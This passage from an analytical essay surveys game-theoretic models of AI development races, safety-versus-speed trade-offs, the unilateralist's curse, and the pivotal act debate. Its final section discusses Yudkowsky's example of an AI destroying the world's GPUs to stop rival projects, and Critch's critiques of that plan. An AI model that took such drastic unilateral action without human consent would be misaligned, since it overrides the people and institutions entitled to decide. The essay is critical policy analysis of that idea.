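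Tan sees this reasoning in the public positions of several AI leaders. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's description of his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors. He also cites Sam Altman's case for American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. These positions fit the incentive, but they don't establish that it caused anyone to speed up, because a company racing for profit would have reason to say much the same.

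### Whether the rival would go ahead anyway

Tan's cancellation relies on the assumption that if one player holds back, a rival deploys anyway, at that moment and just as unsafely. The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the loss from a failure is *H* instead of 100, and it falls on the developer whoever fails. Acting now is worth 60 − 0.4*H*. Waiting is worth 50 if the rival stays out and −0.4*H* if it goes ahead. Acting now is therefore better only if *q*, the chance that the rival goes ahead, exceeds (0.4*H* − 10) / (0.4*H* + 50).

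When *H* is 100, this gives one-third, as before. When *H* is 1,000, the developer has to be 87 percent sure that its rival will go ahead, and when *H* is 10,000, almost 99 percent sure. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters a developer more, unless the developer is certain that its rival will go ahead (*q* is exactly 1), in which case the size of *H* is irrelevant.

One reason a player might be so certain is that both expect the prize to keep growing. Using Tan's thresholds with *D* at 100, suppose that *V* is now 10 but will one day pass 102. At that point a player would profit from deploying even if its rival had been willing to wait forever. The rival would then be left with −50, so it would rather deploy at 101 and lose only 0.5. Knowing that, the other player would rather deploy at 100. As with the falling price of a new technology, the same reasoning applies at each earlier value,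 back to the preemption threshold of 2.

If the players instead expect *V* to stay below 102, this chain of reasoning cannot start. When *V* is 10, a player who trusts its rival to wait gets 0 by waiting and −46 by deploying, so both can hold back. They can also hold back if they can make a lasting commitment. The chain is also weaker if safety research makes catastrophe less likely while the prize grows.

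The assumption that the rival would be just as unsafe also needs testing. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer research continues, so a rival that needs another year would presumably deploy a safer system than one deployed today. Suppose the rival's system would have a 0.65 chance of being safe, against 0.5 for a player who deploys now. Under the formula for the saviour premium, *D* then becomes a reason to wait. The preemption threshold rises from 2 to 5 when *D* is 10, and to 32 when *D* is 100.

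It makes no difference if the catastrophe would hurt one player more than the other, although Tan lists equal harm as a limitation of the model. Each player compares only its own two payoffs, and its own harm, *D*, appears in both. It would matter if a player lost more from a catastrophe it caused than from one its rival caused, which is the idea behind proposals to make developers liable.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the research organisation RAND, models a race in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. The winner gets a payoff of *A* and the loser gets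 *B*. If either country accelerates, the expected payoff for both falls by *c* because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), but it loses *c* by accelerating. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, whereas if *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable. For restraint to be stable, *c* therefore has to exceed only this expected gain, which may be much less than *A* − *B*, the whole difference between winning and losing.

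For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings a gain of 20 before the cost. One country's expected payoffs are:

| What happens | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the other country accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When *c* is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. When *c* is 30, it does better by holding back if the other holds back too. But if the other accelerates, a country still gains 20 by accelerating too, however large *c* is, because it incurs *c* either way. Abraham and colleagues' model therefore contains the same cancellation as Tan's. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues treat it as one of two things the rival might do.

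Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even when the shared danger, *c*, is very large. As in Conitzer's coordination game, countries need less trust to avoid it as the danger grows. When *c* is 30, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too, but when *c* is 100, a chance above one-fifth is enough. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way, but acknowledge that real governments may not.

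They also consider countries that invest round after round, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it arrives, ordinary AI progress brings returns, which might be higher at a slower pace than at a reckless one. Suppose that each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives and that *c* is 10, so that a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if it brings in at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to bring in at least 10 more per round. So two countries might proceed carefully for years and then stop doing so when both think AGI is near.

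Tan says the RAND model describes countries before a race begins and his own describes a race already under way. But rivals can already be racing even though each would slow down if the other did. Tan's model fits best at the very end of a race, when a rival has a dangerous system ready and will deploy it whatever anyone else does. The RAND model fits governments that are still choosing how fast to develop AI and can respond to each other.

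Tan accepts that a leader could ignore the preemption threshold and hold out for a safer system if it had reliable evidence that its rival couldn't deploy for some time. But he warns that good information can have the opposite effect on the laggard. If the laggard learns that the leader is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system first.

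## How competition lowers safety standards

Tan's laggard releases its system too early. Competition can also make a system more dangerous without changing its release date. Suppose a developer with 100 engineers plans to release a model in June, and then a rival appears. The developer might act too early by releasing in March, or prepare too little by keeping the June date but moving 30 engineers from safety testing to making the model more capable. An outsider who looked only at release dates would miss the second change. A rule delaying the release until September might not help, since the developer could spend the extra months on capability too.

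### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

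A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points in skill, but dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If µ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the least careful team almost always wins.

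Suppose first that there are two teams and that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.01/2 on average. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* is µ/(2*e*), so neither team wants to change its safety level from there. (If this comes to more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.)

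With *n* teams, the 2 becomes *n*. Each team wins less often, so it less often suffers the results of its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before by reducing safety. If µ and *e* are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *g*, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the second team, so it prefers to do that as long as *s* is no higher than *g*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses exactly that level. When enmity *e* is 1 and the gap *g* is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, accepting a 70 percent chance of disaster to keep the second team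 from overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
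| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability are perfectly safe, and the danger rises as they learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. Since the stronger team wins, there is serious danger only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close. This is why doubling µ, in the fourth row, reduces the danger much more when capabilities are private than when they are public.

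The bottom row is an exception. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but when teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

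The model assumes that safety work always slows a team down. If some safety work also made an AI more useful, teams would have a reason to do it even in a close race.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their two competitors are states, and the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in score and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

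Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners does little to raise a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful.

Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that know they are level will both cut corners if the smallest advantage decides the race, but they have much less reason to do so if the result is partly a lottery. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, states are safer if they can see each other, because those that are far apart learn that they needn't compete so hard. (States that don't even know their own capability are still at least as safe as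 states that know only their own.)

An outside assessment of a developer's progress, like METR's of Anthropic, could therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on how close the rivals turned out to be and how much a small lead was worth.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. This fits the model, but the war also changed a great deal in those years, and the researchers chose the case to illustrate their argument, not to test it.

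In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for example through a risky test before anyone has won. Each state's precautions then affect only part of the danger, so it has less reason to take them. If winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both can end up choosing half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This version seems closer to AI development than a race with a single dangerous moment at the end, since several companies test powerful models at the same time.

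### Close and distant rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when information is public, the leader is always in more danger from a close rival than from a distant one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a more mixed conclusion. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. At any point, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

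In one example, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying a version one level below that carries a 1 percent risk. A state that lags behind has to take the 11 percent risk to compete at all. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version at a 1 percent risk, because that version is now one level below the best it can build.

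Whether the laggard gambles depends partly on its enmity, *e*. In a simplified case, a disaster has a payoff of −1, losing has a payoff of −*e* and winning has a payoff of 0. The laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 4 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Deploying therefore changes its expected payoff by 0.04*e* − 0.11(1 − *e*), which is positive when *e* is above about 0.73. Above that level, the laggard will gamble even though it is almost three times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

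Stafford and colleagues find that a level race tends to be safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the laggard's technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. If enmity or that chance is low, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous. Chinese AI developers are about half a year behind, which may well be close enough for them to gamble. In that case, much depends on how bad they and their government think losing would be.

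Making a technology safer can also increase the overall chance of disaster. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent, but they can both choose not to if the risk is above about 20 percent. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make disaster more likely, because the states would start using a technology that had been too dangerous to use. Lowering the risk from 16 to 5 percent would help, since they would be using it anyway. More hostile states deploy at higher levels of risk, so safety research is more likely to help them.

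### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should force developers to be careful. In its model, developers race in pairs towards a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed, *v*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Developers mostly copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try a strategy at random, as in models of evolution, rather than working out an equilibrium.

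If the prize is close, two unsafe developers reach it *v* times as fast as two safe ones, but each has a probability *p* of losing its winnings. Over the same period, they earn on average *v*(1 − *p*) times as much as safe developers. When *v* is 1.5, both developers are better off being safe if *p* is above 33 percent.

But copying still favours unsafe development well above that level. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, a safe developer gets a quarter of the prize on average, because it gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so it averages three quarters, or three times as much, before counting speed and setbacks. With those included, safe development spreads only if 3 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is below 1, which requires *p* to be above 78 percent.

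Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, regulation has no effect because developers are already careful, and below it, regulation delays a benefit that is worth the risk. If unsafe development is three times as fast as safe development, the range becomes 67 to 89 percent.

These numbers include only the developers' own gains and losses. Suppose each setback also harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer. Two unsafe developers then produce a net benefit of 1.5 × (1 − 2*p*) for every 1 that safe developers produce, so safety is better for developers and outsiders combined once *p* is above 17 percent. This removes much of the range in which regulation seemed harmful.

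If the prize is far off, developers care more about what they earn along the way, and safe development can spread without a regulator. Han and colleagues also find some long races in which a regulator should encourage more risk-taking. A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how long the race will last and how dangerous unsafe development is, but AI experts disagree widely about both.

### An experiment with real players

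All these models assume a rule for how competitors choose. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually choose in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They paired participants recruited online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

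Unsafe also paid more in every round. Two players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who always chose Unsafe, and half that for someone who chose it half the time.

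Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. On average, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

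The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in regressions that controlled for other factors.

With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, compared with about 7 each for two who always choose Unsafe. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that many of them were not weighing the risk carefully.

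Fernández Domingos and Han then used exploratory models to look for other patterns. The table gives estimates from the most detailed of these models and from the type of model they had registered in advance. A positive number means players were more likely to choose Unsafe.

| What might predict an Unsafe choice | Exploratory model | Registered type of model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
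| Each step the player is ahead | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Change in the effect of each step if the player last chose Unsafe | 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) | 0.350 (*p* = 0.083) |

The coefficients are in log-odds. If a player last chose Safe and would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, a rival who last chose Unsafe raises that chance to about 65 percent (a coefficient of 0.607). If both players last chose Safe, being one step behind raises a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent.

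Researchers choose an exploratory analysis after seeing the data, and some of the many patterns they could look for will appear by chance. If someone tests 20 patterns that don't exist, on average one will pass the usual 5 percent test. A *p*-value of 0.002 is still fairly strong evidence that players responded to their rivals, and people commonly reciprocate in repeated games. But neither this effect nor the effect of position passes the 5 percent test in the registered type of model, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The estimates also don't show that one player's choice caused the other's, since both choices depend on what happened earlier in the game.

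The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate of −0.296 applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the effect becomes −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, position made no significant difference. The effect after both players chose Safe also loses significance (*p* = 0.113) if the model leaves out what the player did in the first round.

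The players were members of the public competing for a few pounds, while AI developers answer to colleagues, regulators and investors. A player who caused a setback lost only their own earnings, and a player who stayed behind was completely safe, whereas falling behind does not protect a developer from a shared catastrophe.

Every participant had a rival and faced the same rules for winning, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful. Because Unsafe paid more in every round, some people might have chosen it just as often without a rival. To test this, researchers would need to compare these players with others who play the same game alone or for a much smaller prize.

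## When the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

Each player in that experiment had a rival to beat, but people can also take a harmful step when nobody is competing. Suppose five charities each have a copy of the same AI model, which designs viruses for delivering gene therapy, and must decide whether to publish it. All five want to save as many lives as possible, and none cares who publishes or benefits from going first. Publication would in fact do more harm than good, because some people would use the model to design dangerous viruses. The charities study the question separately, and any of them could get it wrong. If four decide against publishing and one decides in favour, the model goes online and nobody can get the copies back.

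Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when several actors share a goal, each judges with some error whether a step would serve it, and any of them can take the step alone. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one decides in favour, and the temperature drops for everybody.

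They also cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought them there, but there were almost none until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How often someone gets it wrong

In the model, a step has a true value *V*, which is positive if the step would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows *V*. Each actor's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and are as likely to be negative as positive.

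Let *V* be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead wrongly only if its error is above 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. It holds back the other 84 percent of the time. Five actors all hold back with a probability of 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42 percent, so there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. In general, if *F*(−*V*) is the chance that one actor holds back, the chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is:

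1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts if *V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if *V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Each actor in this model makes an unbiased estimate, but the actor with the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. With five actors, it is too high by 1.16 on average, so the most optimistic actor would typically put the value of this step at about +0.16.

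The chance of a mistake depends on how large the harm is relative to the errors, not on its absolute size, so the right-hand column doesn't show that nobody would take a disastrous step by mistake. If *V* is −100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 100, at least one of five actors will go wrong 58 percent of the time, as before. Releasing a powerful AI system may do enormous harm, but the people considering it also differ enormously in their estimates of that harm.

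The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. AI developers read the same papers and run many of the same safety tests, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls from 58 percent to about 41 percent. If all five make exactly the same error, it falls to 16 percent, because they are in effect one actor.

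Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse can arise even when a step is reversible, though irreversibility makes it worse. Others waste effort undoing a reversible step, and the two sides may end up repeatedly reversing each other's actions. When nobody can undo the step, the first actor to take it by mistake decides the outcome for everyone.

### With and without a race

Some remedies for a race would do nothing about the unilateralist's curse. If a government made AI companies share all their profits equally, they would have much less reason to hurry, but their estimates of whether a system was safe wouldn't change, so the most optimistic company would still release too much. Better safety tests would reduce the curse even if companies stayed just as competitive. If a new test halved the typical error in each actor's estimate, the chance that at least one of five actors wrongly went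 ahead would fall from 58 to 11 percent.

The two problems combine when each developer thinks it is the safest, because Tan's saviour premium then gives each an extra reason to go first. Suppose that releasing a system is actually worth −1, and that each of five developers expects a rival to release anyway, with a result worth −0.5. Each developer releases its system if it estimates the value of doing so at more than −0.5. A single developer wrongly releases 31 percent of the time, and at least one of the five does so 84 percent of the time.

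A race also makes it harder to learn from others' inaction. If the five charities know that they all have the same model and that nobody has published it, each can infer that the others probably think publication is a bad idea. An AI developer that sees no release from its rivals can't infer this as easily, because the rivals may not have finished building their systems.

### Deliberating, adjusting and deferring

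Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under it, an actor who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This requires them to know who the others are, have time to talk, and be able to share what they know safely. Sharing may not be safe when the question is whether to publish a dangerous discovery, because telling every possible discoverer about it may be almost as bad as publishing it. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

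The second way needs no communication. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else is going to act, so it should ask how good the step looks on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, write this as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(*V* | win) = P(win | *V*) × P(*V*) / P(win)

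The actor whose estimate decides the matter is like the winner of an auction, who has usually overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than its own estimate, and an actor should likewise go ahead only if it estimates the step's value to be well above zero. If the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. To find the threshold, an actor has to know roughly how many others there are and how wrong they tend to be, and must expect them to adjust in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

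The third way is to form one's own opinion but let the group, or one member of it, decide. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest actor decide, would lift the curse, because the group would then make mistakes only as often as one person does. The paper suggests more acceptable rules, such as obeying existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go and following the result.

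The table compares these methods for five actors, using the same errors as before. The last row adds a rule that everyone must agree.

| How the five decide | A harmful step (*V* = −1) goes ahead | A useful step (*V* = 1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can act | 58% | Over 99% |
| One of them, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only above the best threshold | 8% | 95% |
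| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All of them must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does almost as well as averaging the estimates, and the actors need to share much less information. But somebody has to organise the vote, and the losers have to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues mention a similar case from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines. Deferring to the law is easier where a law exists, but national laws alone can't solve an international problem. If each country decides for itself whether to allow a technology, the most optimistic country can decide for everyone, just as the most optimistic scientist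 could.

It is also hard to say who should vote. Those who can take the step are easy to identify, but they may be more optimistic than everyone else. People who thought AI too dangerous to build didn't start AI companies, so a vote among AI companies would leave them out, along with nearly everyone else the decision affects. There are also reasons to exclude some voters. If one of five countries plans to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may think it unfair to let that country influence a decision that will bind only them.

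### Whether careful actors escape it

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, emphasises that the alarming figures apply to naive actors, who follow their own judgment without considering why nobody else has acted. In its simpler model, a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor's impression of it is correct with some fixed probability.

If that probability is 75 percent, an actor with a favourable impression thinks the step is 75 percent likely to be good. But if it is one of five actors and the other four all have unfavourable impressions, the chance that the step is good is only 1 in 28, or under 4 percent. Since an actor's choice matters only if the other four hold back, it might conclude that it should never act.

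This reasoning undermines itself. If all five actors follow it, they all hold back whatever their impressions, so four actors holding back is no evidence of what those four think. The fifth then has only its own impression to go on, and should act if that impression is favourable. In the equilibrium that the post works out, actors with unfavourable impressions hold back, and those with favourable ones act only some of the time, or 43 percent of the time when there are five actors.

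Five naive actors make the wrong choice 38 percent of the time, either by acting when the step is bad or by holding back when it is good. Five rational actors are wrong 29 percent of the time. A single actor deciding for all five would be wrong 25 percent of the time, and a majority vote only 10 percent. Rationality helps a lot when the group is large. As the number of naive actors grows, it becomes practically certain that one of them will take a harmful step. With rational actors, the chance levels off at about 42 percent, which is still a poor result when the step is irreversible.

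### The record of acting alone

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the race model in *Racing to the precipice*, accepts the theory but thinks society often deals with the problem already. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on even though other groups may have rejected it, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets similarly rely on entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless, and most of those ideas fail without doing much harm.

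Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where nothing catches a mistake later. He lists three such areas:

- **Small chances of extreme harm.** Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them relied on the usual reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Nobody had designed those reviews for a possible pandemic.
- **Under-regulated activities.** Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution, so nobody stopped the company that put lead in petrol.
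- **New technologies.** Regulators rarely prepare for these in advance, and a large technology company can give a new product to a great many people at once.

He thought future AI belonged to all three. His argument therefore weakens the case for a general principle of conformity but strengthens the case for caution about AI. It also suggests asking whether anyone else could still stop or reverse a step after an actor has taken it.

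*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, makes a stronger objection. It cites people who did a great deal of good by acting independently, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. It argues that people already have many reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that adding another would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, it recommends arguing about the specific danger.

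These examples are weaker than they look. The model describes actors who share the same goals, but Tubman and Schindler acted against people who didn't share theirs. A commenter on the post makes the same point about Galileo and the Church. The post also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov relied on his own judgment, but he used it to avoid setting off something irreversible.

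Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably opposed leaking it, so a vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote including the public might have gone the other way. They also suggest that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. That benefit wouldn't carry over to a field where people are already willing to act alone.

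Another reason not to rely too much on the historical record is that nobody could look back on a unilateral act that had ended human history. We would see a record of survivable mistakes whether or not such acts were likely.

### When anyone can say no

The curse also works in reverse when any one of several actors can block a useful step, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. In the table above, a step worth +1 that needs the agreement of all five actors goes ahead only 42 percent of the time. It is blocked as often as a harmful step goes ahead when any one of them can act alone. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each veto its resolutions. They often do so out of national interest, but they also appeal to the common good. For example, the United States vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hurt peace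 talks.

A veto may still be the better rule when wrongly releasing a system would be much worse than wrongly withholding it. If five developers wrongly refuse to release a system, they can reconsider the next year with better evidence, but they can't undo a disaster caused by releasing it.

A single actor can sometimes block caution as easily as progress. If a pause in AI development works only when every leading developer joins, any one of them can undermine it by continuing. One optimistic developer may therefore be enough both to release a dangerous system and to defeat an agreement not to release any.

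### The pivotal act debate

One response to this problem is for the first developer with a sufficiently powerful AI to stop everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, calls such a step a "pivotal act". His argument has four premises:

1. **Refusing to build AGI only buys time.** The chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well.
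2. **Building only a weak, safe system doesn't help.** Somebody else will build a dangerous one soon afterwards.
3. **The first developer must therefore use its AI to prevent this.** It has to do so while few others have AGI.
4. **No weak AI could do it.** Any system powerful enough to stop every other project would also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned.

Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He makes the argument mainly to show that aligning a harmless system isn't enough, but it also implies that somebody must take a drastic step without waiting for everyone's consent.

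His standard for acceptable risk shows how bad he thinks the alternative is. He would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense if nearly everyone will die otherwise, but it also means he would go ahead at a level of risk that would horrify someone who thought the alternative was, say, ten years of difficult negotiations.

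Two months before *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans of this kind in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction if people don't align it carefully, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone has built a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he denies that the first developer should use its AGI to destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that long before it has AGI, a developer will probably have other surprising systems it can show to influential outsiders who don't yet take the danger seriously. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the developer doesn't have to act alone at the last minute.

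Most of Critch's argument concerns what happens before anyone performs a pivotal act. He expects the plan itself to cause harm in several ways:

- Employees change jobs, so rivals find out about the plan. They then have more reason to get there first, if only to keep some control over the future.
- Rivals start to fear for their physical safety, which makes them more desperate and less careful.
- The developer has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and it will have trouble trusting them or getting anyone else to cooperate.
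- Once the team has a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody can stop them.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down AI hardware quickly, in case an AI escapes or a country develops AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning to do it themselves.

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) responds directly to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. It accepts Yudkowsky's fourth premise, that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, and treats it as a reason for no single actor to attempt one. Critch proposes a "pivotal process", in which many companies and governments each make part of the change. In his example, they greatly improve internet security and install devices in different countries that can disable computers running rogue AI. The world would change piece by piece, so people would have more time to object to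 each part.

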